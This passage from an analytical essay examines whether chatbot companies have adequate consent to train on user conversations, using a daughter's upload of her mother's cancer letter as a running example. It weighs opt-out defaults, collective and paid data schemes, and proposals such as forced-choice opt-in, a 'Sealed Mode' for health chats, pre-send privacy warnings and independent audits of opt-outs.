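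This is a good argument against asking for consent everywhere, but it is weaker against asking chatbot users, most of whom would see one or two such requests. Solove also worries that a recorded "yes" emboldens companies, whereas the doubtful permission from an opt-out may keep them cautious. He offers no measurements of this, and chatbot companies' behavior doesn't fit his claim well. Those with opt-out defaults have kept chats for years and treated a thumbs-down as permission to train on a whole conversation.

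Opt-in also leaves open how much one "yes" should cover. An American law once required a company to get a customer's consent each time it disclosed which video she had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change to make sharing on social media easier, and Congress allowed a single consent to cover everything a person watched for two years. The law professor William McGeveran objected that people think about what a video reveals when they decide whether to share it, but with blanket consent may forget that there are some they would rather hide.

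A single training switch is broader still, since it has no end date. If the daughter had opted in while asking about recipes, her permission would also have covered the letter. Asking again whenever a chat turned to health would help, but more requests would bring back some of the fatigue. Each decision may also affect later ones. *Contextual Consent* (2026) reports this effect, drawing on a randomised field experiment on a large platform.

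### Consent cannot carry the weight

Solove (2013) used the term "privacy self-management" in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, eleven years before *Murky Consent*, for a system in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits themselves. One of his objections was that costs and benefits are better assessed across society than one person at a time. For example, no single user can weigh the effects of millions of people's feedback on a chatbot.

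Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, go further and argue that even perfectly informed consent would fail. Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A few had told it by signing up for its baby shower registry. Target's analysts worked out what these women bought that others didn't, then looked for the same pattern in everyone else's purchases. This let Target make a good guess about women who had not volunteered the information. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority".

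It also means that one person's refusal matters less as more people agree. Suppose a company wants to know what share of people who ask about a staging code later ask about making a will. With a representative sample of 10,000 consenting users, it can estimate this to within about one percentage point. Adding the daughter would move the estimate by at most a hundredth of a point. Even if she refuses, the company can still apply the result to her.

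Target was scoring particular customers, while a chatbot company is mainly trying to improve its answers, so the worry doesn't carry over completely. But language models can already guess personal details from a stranger's posts, and they learned to do this from other people's text. Opting out of training doesn't stop the next model from guessing such details about the daughter.

A different argument comes from medical ethics. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a way of waiving particular duties. For example, a surgeon has a duty not to cut people open. A patient who consents to having her appendix removed waives that duty for one operation, but the surgeon's other duties to her remain. Consent therefore makes sense only where there is already a duty to waive.

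If consent works by waiving duties, as Manson and O'Neill argue, it is unclear what a chatbot user waives by agreeing to "Improve the model for everyone." In much of the United States, a company that discloses its training has no clear legal duty to avoid training on the chat, so the setting mostly reflects what the company has decided to offer. The legal scholar Ella Corren makes the related complaint that consent mechanisms often give companies unchecked power to regulate. Manson and O'Neill's account also implies that the daughter can't consent for her mother, because the daughter can waive only the duties the company owes to the daughter herself.

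Bietti makes a similar point with the example of a dinner guest. If I invite my neighbour to dinner, I can't complain that he is in my house, but I can still complain if he picks up my tax returns and reads them. Bietti criticizes online platforms for treating one click as a free pass that rules out every later complaint.

Bietti argues that consent makes an action acceptable only if the right is one that people can give up, the consent doesn't significantly harm third parties, and there is no objectionable imbalance of power behind it. To illustrate the last condition, Bietti imagines Bill, who lets John eat his snack at school after John has bullied him repeatedly. Bill may have agreed freely on this occasion, but that doesn't make John's action acceptable.

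Bietti was writing mainly about platforms that profile people for advertising, and the argument about power is harder to make against a chatbot whose users can switch off training and lose nothing. But the condition about third parties fits chats well, because people often paste in other people's letters and messages. That condition concerns only people who are "significantly" affected, though. If the filters remove everything that could identify the mother, training on the letter may affect her so little that the daughter's consent is enough.

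The obvious objection to this whole line of thought is that somebody has to decide, and if it isn't the user it will be an official who thinks they know better. Solove takes this seriously. Some people are glad to trade their data for a discount, and a law that overrode every badly informed choice would leave people hardly any choices at all. He therefore proposes to keep consent but treat it as "murky", a weak licence that comes with four duties. The company must:

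- ask in a way that suits the risk, with opt-in for greater risks and deliberate obstacles to snap decisions for high ones
- use data only in ways people would reasonably expect
- put users' interests before its own
- avoid unreasonable risks to users or to society

Solove mentions that a company couldn't authorise AI training just by adding a line to its privacy notice if people wouldn't reasonably expect the training. Chatbot users may expect some training, since most regular users in Britain have heard of it, but far fewer know that staff may read their chats. The duty of loyalty would be the most demanding of the four, and it has the same vagueness that critics found in Balkin's information fiduciaries.

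Bietti answers the charge of paternalism with a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Restricting people's choices for their own good is likely to seem justified when the choice often leads to very serious loss, having the choice does little to prevent that loss, people lose little of value by not choosing for themselves, and the mistake is so common that the restriction doesn't single anyone out as inferior. Bietti thinks that agreeing to platforms' standard terms meets these conditions. Agreeing to training on ordinary chats probably doesn't, because very serious loss is unlikely, so banning people from volunteering their own recipes would be paternalistic. But a rule against training on a mother's diagnosis that her daughter shared in a chat isn't paternalistic, because it protects the mother from her daughter's choice.

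The weaknesses of consent don't show that companies may stop offering a choice. According to a summary of the book *The Privacy Fallacy*, valid consent is unattainable in the information economy, yet a refusal can still be valid. Both can be true because the daughter would need to know a great deal to authorise open-ended uses of the letter, but could decide to keep it to herself knowing very little.

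### Permission should be collective

If one person's choice affects many others, perhaps the others should have a say. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) argues for this with a story about tattoos. Adam, a former gang member who regrets his past, posts photos of his tattoos on a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the site and uses the photos to train software for the police. The police then detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

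Adam agreed to share his photos, and he approves of how the company used them. Stronger privacy rights for Adam wouldn't help Ben, because Adam wouldn't use them. Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical, and the relation between Adam and everyone who shares his tattoo horizontal. Data law deals almost entirely with vertical relations, although companies collect data largely because it lets them draw conclusions about groups. Viljoen concludes that individual rights can't represent people like Ben and that democratic institutions should govern how companies produce and use data.

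Training on feedback also puts users in a horizontal relation, because one person's ratings help to shape other people's replies.

One could reply that Ben needs a rule that stops the police from detaining people because of a tattoo, not a vote on Adam's photos. Viljoen could accept the rule and point out that passing it would be a democratic decision. That seems right, but it brings the proposal close to ordinary legislation, which Bietti also wants.

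Collective permission differs more clearly from individual consent, and is more troubling, when it overrides a person who objects. Most users have few chats as sensitive as the daughter's, so a majority might vote to allow training on everything. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* imagines a world of member-run "data coalitions" whose members sometimes go along with decisions they didn't want. They can leave for another coalition, but may lose access to some services if they do. The outcome also depends on who belongs to the group. A national vote would include the mother, but a vote of the chatbot's users would again leave her out.

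Another argument for bargaining as a group treats chats as a kind of work. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and their co-authors object to the usual exchange of free services for data. A few large companies acquire most of the data, and this buying power, which economists call monopsony, means they can keep the price at zero because people have nowhere better to sell. The proposed remedies include competition, a minimum "data wage" and data labour unions, which could certify the quality of members' data and call strikes.

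The daughter would be surprised to hear that she was working when she asked about her mother's cancer. Jonker (2024), in *Is Data Labor?*, agrees that supplying data lacks most of what people ordinarily associate with work, such as its importance in their lives. But he thinks this only explains why calling it labour sounds strange. Labour law exists because workers bargain from a weak position, and users are in a similar one. They can't negotiate the terms, and leaving gets harder as a service becomes more useful to them. A chatbot that remembers two years of conversations is harder to leave for this reason, though not as hard as a social network, since the daughter doesn't need her friends to move with her.

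Payment is the weakest part of the proposal. If a company divided $1 billion a year equally among 500 million users, each would get $2. MIT Technology Review also questions whether such payments would be enough, and suggests that society might settle on a more collective approach to data. Payment also wouldn't entitle the daughter to sell her mother's diagnosis.

A union could do more by bargaining over terms, such as how long a company keeps chats or whether rating a chat overrides an opt-out. A company with millions of other chats can ignore one person's refusal, but it might not be able to ignore a refusal by millions of people. By Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument, though, the company could probably go on training without much difficulty if a tenth of its users kept sharing their chats and were reasonably typical of the rest.

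### Where the positions part

These disagreements come down to four questions, each of which is partly factual and partly moral.

| Question | What evidence could settle | What evidence could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Is training on chats low-risk? | How often reviewers recognise people, or models and agents leak details | How much risk a company may impose without asking |
| Are the benefits shared fairly? | Who gets better answers, and who gets the profits | What users, and the people they write about, deserve in return |
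| Does refusing have a real cost? | What people lose when they opt out, and how hard it is to do | How large a loss makes a choice unfree |
| Can one person authorise effects on others? | Whether those effects happen, and how large they are | Whether anyone may accept them on another person's behalf |

The penalty for refusing is the easiest to check, and it differs by company. In May 2025, it was greater for Gemini users, who lost their saved chats, than for ChatGPT users. The argument from unequal power is much weaker where users can refuse without penalty and know it.

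Better evidence about risk would change some people's minds but not others'. If independent auditors found that filters made almost every chat untraceable, the case for notice and an opt-out would become much stronger, and Solove would presumably accept a lighter form of consent. Someone who agrees with Ripstein about the harmless nap would still object. If the auditors instead found frequent leaks, defenders of the opt-out default would have to give it up by their own reasoning.

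Users get better models, including those who pay nothing and those who refuse to contribute. But the company gets the profits, and the mother may get nothing if she never uses a chatbot. Whether that is unfair depends on what one thinks people are owed for something that took them no effort but that the company couldn't have produced on its own.

Requiring opt-in is more compatible with the criticisms of consent than it looks. A company could be required to get the daughter's permission and also meet other standards, as a surgeon is. The real conflict is over whether silence is enough, as defenders of the default think it is for low-risk uses, and whether a group may overrule someone who has said no.

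The question about other people is the most moral of the four, and it matters most for the letter. If the daughter can't authorise the use of her mother's diagnosis, improving the screen she sees won't help. The company would have to ask the mother, remove whatever could identify her, or leave the letter out of the training data.

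## What would adequate consent look like in practice?

A company could get much closer to real permission from the daughter by changing a few screens. Protecting her mother would take more, because she never sees those screens. Christakis makes ten recommendations to companies, and King and colleagues make five to companies and lawmakers. Some of the changes they recommend already exist in some products.

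### Asking with no answer selected

King and colleagues want lawmakers to make training opt-in, and say that companies should never opt children in by default.

A forced choice would also reach willing people who never open the settings. The user must pick yes or no before continuing, and the company preselects neither. This would have added one tap to Anthropic's 2025 pop-up.

The wording of the request also matters. King and colleagues object to OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", as guilt-shaming, because it suggests that anyone who refuses is letting others down. A more neutral version, written for this report, might read: "May we train future models on your chats? Our staff or contractors may read some of them. You can change your answer later, but finished models will keep what they have learned."

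A single yes or no may still cover too many uses. Christakis wants separate controls for training, for product analytics and debugging, and for safety. He limits them to three because a long list of settings would defeat the purpose. There is a good case for a fourth, over whether people may read chats to prepare training data, because far more of the British users in Malki and colleagues' survey worried about staff reading their chats than about training.

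King and colleagues also want a federal privacy law and short, standardised documents about training data rather than longer privacy policies. They encourage privacy-preserving technology, including models that run on people's own computers so that no company receives the chat.

They propose that companies filter personal information out of chats and uploaded files by default, which would help the mother more directly than their other proposals. They treat health data, like social security numbers, as easy to remove. That seems optimistic, because a diagnosis can run through a whole conversation, whereas a social security number has a fixed format.

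### Separating history, retention and training

Christakis recommends letting people keep their full chat history with training off, so that they lose nothing by refusing. In February 2026, Gemini users still had to give up their saved chats to refuse training, but ChatGPT already lets users keep theirs, so the change is feasible.

He also says that the training choice shouldn't affect how long a company stores chats. That would end the gap between Anthropic's 30-day and five-year storage periods. The recommendation is hard to apply literally, because a company can't train on a chat it has already deleted, and preparing a training run may take longer than a month. A workable version would let the user choose how long the company keeps the training copy, perhaps up to a year.

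### Ratings that don't override a refusal

Christakis wants companies to stop treating a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission to train on a whole conversation when the user has opted out. If they won't, he says, they should at least show a warning that users can't miss.

A company could record only the rating, then ask for the conversation separately. After the daughter's thumbs-down, it might ask whether she wants to send the conversation too, leaving out the photograph unless she adds it. The company would receive fewer of the full conversations behind complaints, which are some of the most useful chats it gets. But the people who agreed would know which chat they were sharing and roughly what was in it, which a general setting can't ensure.

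### Christakis's other proposals

One of Christakis's remaining recommendations is Sealed Mode, a protected space for sensitive topics. Most of the others concern things users can't easily find out.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Publish the measures taken against memorisation and the risk that remains | Users can't judge how likely a model is to repeat their words |
| State in the chat window that people may read chats, and how long the company keeps the ones they read | This information is often on help pages |
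| Tell users when a chat goes to a reviewer, or give them a log | Users can't tell whether anyone has read a particular chat |
| Work through the legal and trust questions before putting advertising in chats | Advertising gives companies a reason to keep and analyse more conversations |
| Say which teams and suppliers can read the full text | A promise not to sell data doesn't answer this |
| Announce transfers to connected services as they happen, and let users stop them | Details from a chat can reach another service without the user noticing |
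| Separate running the service from improving it | "Improvement" can mean almost anything |

Telling users about human review conflicts with de-identification, because a company that has removed the link between a conversation and an account no longer knows whom to tell. It could send the notice just before removing the link.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis's most ambitious proposal is a clearly labelled part of the chatbot for sensitive topics, starting with health. In Sealed Mode, the company would:

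- not train on the conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions
- use what it learned about the user only within Sealed Mode
- show no advertising there and not use the chats to target it elsewhere
- delete conversations quickly by default
- let staff read them only in exceptional cases that meet written criteria
- log every access and have someone independent review the logs

Temporary chats already keep conversations out of training, but they are meant to be disposable. If the daughter used one for the letter, the chatbot wouldn't remember her mother's medicines before the next appointment. Sealed Mode could keep a health profile that she could view and delete. Temporary chats also do less than Sealed Mode to limit what people inside the company can see.

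Christakis wants technical limits to replace promises where possible. He points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, which run AI on secured hardware designed so that the companies can't read the data. These systems show that private processing can work for ordinary consumers. But Apple's system keeps no data after it responds, so a lasting health profile would need separate storage, such as an encrypted file on the user's phone.

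OpenAI's health feature shows why a promise not to train on conversations may not be enough. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026), OpenAI described a separate space for health and said it did not train its foundation models on conversations there. It planned to suggest that users who started a health conversation elsewhere move to that space. The next day, EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) quoted a lawyer at the privacy group warning that OpenAI could change its terms at any time.

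The current terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still rules out training on records that users sync from a hospital or a health app, but it allows training on conversations that refer to those records, depending on the user's settings. The product changed between the two documents, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily broken a promise to existing users. But a person who remembers the January announcement could be wrong about what happens to her chats today.

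Sealing chats might also strengthen the case for protecting them in court. Christakis argues in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that companies can't credibly ask for something like legal privilege for conversations they treat as broadly reusable.

For the mother, the main advantage of Sealed Mode is that it protects her without anyone needing her consent. But it works only if her daughter uses it, and her daughter may not realise that she should use it for a question about a staging code.

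### A warning before sending

A prompt could help when someone is about to share too much. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested such a prompt on ten computer science students, who each used a simulated version of ChatGPT in two sessions. The students summarised emails, searched contracts and drafted messages, using documents in which the researchers had planted personal details. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about privacy.

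In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing a name, address, email address, phone number, date of birth or social security number. The student could replace the detail with a label, swap in a fake one or make it more general, for example by keeping only the year of birth. The panel also included the training and memory settings. The researchers chose not to flag health and financial details so that they could see whether students would protect those themselves.

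Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and nobody opened the privacy settings. With the panel, nine tried to send planted details in their main tasks. Three disguised everything the panel flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. Four students turned training off. Another said "I would opt out of this" but left it on after reading ChatGPT's description of the setting.

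The panel was much less effective for details it didn't flag. Only one student looked for other details to remove. Four more noticed some, or knew there might be some, but did nothing. One student admitted to being more careful with their own details than with other people's, which suggests that the mother's details may get less protection than the user's own. Another stopped disguising details after opting out of training, though opting out doesn't stop staff from reading chats.

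The study was small and used invented data. Everyone saw the panel in the second session, so practice could explain part of the change, but it seems unlikely that practice alone made students start disguising names. With a similar panel, the daughter would probably remove her mother's name and date of birth if she had typed them. The panel would also need to read photographs and recognise a diagnosis to be much use with the letter.

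### Asking again, and checking the answer

Even carefully given consent covers uses that the company hasn't thought of yet. Dynamic consent, which researchers developed for medical studies, would let the daughter decide about those uses as they arise. The company would need to ask her before each new kind of use, such as training a companion chatbot or letting agents with internet access handle users' images, but not before every new model. If she didn't answer, her permission would continue to cover only the old uses.

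To let people withdraw earlier chats, the company has to know whose they are. It could wait, say, 60 days before cutting a chat's link to the account and adding it to the training data. The EDPB lists such a delay among its safeguards. If the daughter changed her mind within that time, the company could still find the letter and remove it, but the chat would stay linked to her name for longer.

Adequate consent also requires the company's systems to apply the setting a user chooses. In September 2026, some ChatGPT users said their training switch had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). Nobody has verified these reports, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. An outside audit could determine whether it does.

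Testing the finished model wouldn't be enough, because models rarely repeat a detail that they saw only once. An auditor would need to see the data itself. She could open accounts, turn training off and write 3,000 chats, each containing a unique made-up phrase. She would then search for those phrases among the chats that the company had marked as available for training. If the company wrongly let through one opted-out chat in every 1,000, the chance of finding at least one phrase would be

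1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

Christakis does not settle who should check Sealed Mode. Companies could vouch for themselves, which is quick but hard to verify. They could adopt a technical standard, but it would take time to write. Certification by regulators would be the most credible option, but it might not keep up with the products. The GDPR already provides for certification schemes that regulators could adapt.

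### Conversations people agree to share

Some researchers already ask people to contribute conversations. The WildChat dataset contains a million or more conversations from people who had agreed to share them. In 2023, more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated about 161,000 messages for OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot.

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, came much closer to medical research standards. An ethics board approved it, and the participants, recruited through the paid research site Prolific, gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. The 1,058 participants each chose two tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each. As they chatted, they privately noted why they had sent each message and what they thought of the replies.

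The researchers collected 2,155 conversations and 10,174 of these notes. Leading models had trouble guessing the notes from the conversation alone, and giving models the notes improved their predictions of users' behaviour by about 42% in relative terms. Volunteers can explain what they wanted, whereas a company that trains on ordinary chats has to infer what the daughter wanted from "no, I mean".

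Conversations from volunteers could replace default collection for some purposes. In earlier experiments, small models improved after training on about 14,000 conversations, a number a company could easily collect from volunteers.

Collecting chats from volunteers would work less well for rare events. If one chat in 10,000 is dangerous, a collection the size of ThoughtTrace would contain about 0.2 of them on average, and people planning something dangerous are unlikely to volunteer. Companies mostly collect those chats through safety exceptions anyway.

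Variety is harder to achieve. ThoughtTrace's participants were disproportionately graduates and people aged 18 to 34. About nine in ten of the OpenAssistant volunteers who answered a survey were men. People who know that researchers will read their chats may also avoid the subjects they most need help with, and hardly anyone would have a conversation like the daughter's for a study. A company could instead ask a user for a real chat after it has ended, and show her a masked copy before she decides.

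### Payment and collective bargaining

Attempts to pay people for personal data have a mixed record. In September 2025, an app called Neon became one of the most downloaded in Apple's US store by offering up to $30 a day for recordings of phone calls, which it sold to AI companies. It went offline within days, after TechCrunch found that users could access other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts. Neon said it normally recorded only its own user's side of a call, but the recordings it sold could still include what that user said about other people, such as a relative's illness.

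A company with better security could afford to pay for conversations. A million conversations at $5 each would cost $5 million, or about 6% of the estimated $78 million spent on computing to train GPT-4. But payment attracts people who need the money, and some would invent conversations to earn it.

A different problem for collective schemes is that the platform doesn't have to negotiate. In 2024, the start-up Vana invited Reddit users to download their own data, pool it and vote on selling it to AI developers. More than 100,000 people joined. Reddit, which itself sells access to its users' posts, banned the group's forum and accused Vana of exploiting its data export system.

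MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, has avoided that conflict. People store copies of their health data with it and choose which research projects may use them. Members help govern the cooperative, but they cannot outvote a person who objects to a study. However, MIDATA holds the data itself, whereas chats start out on the AI company's servers.

Even a strong union can struggle to restrict AI training. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI in writing. But their union only reserved the right to argue that training on members' scripts was prohibited. Chatbot users have no union, and none of these schemes has bargained with a chatbot company over its users' conversations.

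### One chat under two schemes

Suppose the daughter has the same conversation twice, first with ChatGPT on its current default settings and then with an invented chatbot that has the stronger protections. In the second case, she has agreed to training in general because she is happy to share her recipes.

| Step | ChatGPT by default | Stronger scheme | Difference for the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
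| Opening an account | Training is on without a choice | The daughter must answer, and says yes | None yet |
| Uploading the letter | OpenAI may train on it | The chatbot notices a medical letter about someone else and suggests Sealed Mode; the daughter accepts | Her diagnosis stays out of training |
| Saying "no, I mean" | It may become a feedback signal | The chatbot uses it only to answer | Nobody trains on a question about her illness |
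| Tapping thumbs-down | OpenAI may train on the whole chat, even after an opt-out | The company receives only the rating unless the daughter adds the chat | The letter doesn't go with the complaint |
| Human review | A contractor may read the masked letter | Staff may read it only after a serious safety alert, and the company logs this | A stranger is much less likely to read about her |
| Opting out the next day | The opt-out covers new chats only | The company also removes recent recipe chats that are still in the waiting period | None, because the letter was already excluded |
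| A new kind of use | The existing permission may cover it | The company asks the daughter again | Her privacy doesn't depend on the answer |
| Checking afterwards | The daughter has to trust OpenAI | An auditor tests whether exclusions work | She benefits without having to do anything |

The daughter gets the same explanation of the staging code either way. Under the stronger scheme, she answers one extra question when she joins and another when she uploads the letter.

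If she dismisses the suggestion and carries on, the company should still leave the letter out of training, because her consent at sign-up couldn't authorise the use of her mother's diagnosis. Software would have to detect such chats, and it will miss some, especially when a user mentions a relative's illness in passing. If it caught 95 in every 100, the other five would go through the ordinary filters, as all 100 do now.

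The mother still doesn't know that a company has her letter. To ask for her permission, the company would have to identify her and find her contact details, which would intrude on her further. Leaving her out of the data is better than asking for her consent.

### What it would cost

**Consent fatigue.** A panel like the one Nezhad and colleagues tested would appear for almost every email users pasted in, and many would soon dismiss it automatically. A company could limit the panel to details that people rarely mean to share, such as another person's medical records.

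Chinese regulators have already dealt with the objection that requiring consent would leave companies with less data. In a draft rule for AI companions, they proposed that companies get each user's separate consent before training on any of their interactions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this the draft's most burdensome operating requirement, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that such data would become almost impossible to obtain.

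The final rule, in force since 15 July 2026, requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rule covers services offering continuing emotional interaction and excludes those that answer factual questions or help with work. The daughter's question about a staging code would probably fall outside the rule.

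Many patients say yes when a hospital asks for their consent at registration, so the prediction that hardly any chatbot users would agree to training on their conversations looks too pessimistic, though only a trial would show how many would agree.

If Sealed Mode keeps most conversations about serious illness out of training, future models may get worse at explaining hospital letters. A company could make up for this by recruiting patients and their families together, so that the person with the diagnosis also agrees. That would be slower than collecting chats by default and would produce fewer of them.

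**Weaker safety monitoring.** Someone planning harm could disguise the plan as a health question to avoid scrutiny. Christakis would have Sealed Mode refuse unrelated requests, run limited automatic checks and pass the most serious cases to a person. This should catch obvious abuse, but it may be worse at catching someone who spreads a plan over many innocent-looking chats. Anthropic looks for such patterns by summarising activity across an account, and it couldn't include sealed chats in those summaries without weakening the seal.

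Most of the other changes wouldn't affect monitoring. A company can check a conversation for danger without training a chatbot on it, so it can ask people properly about training and still look for abuse.
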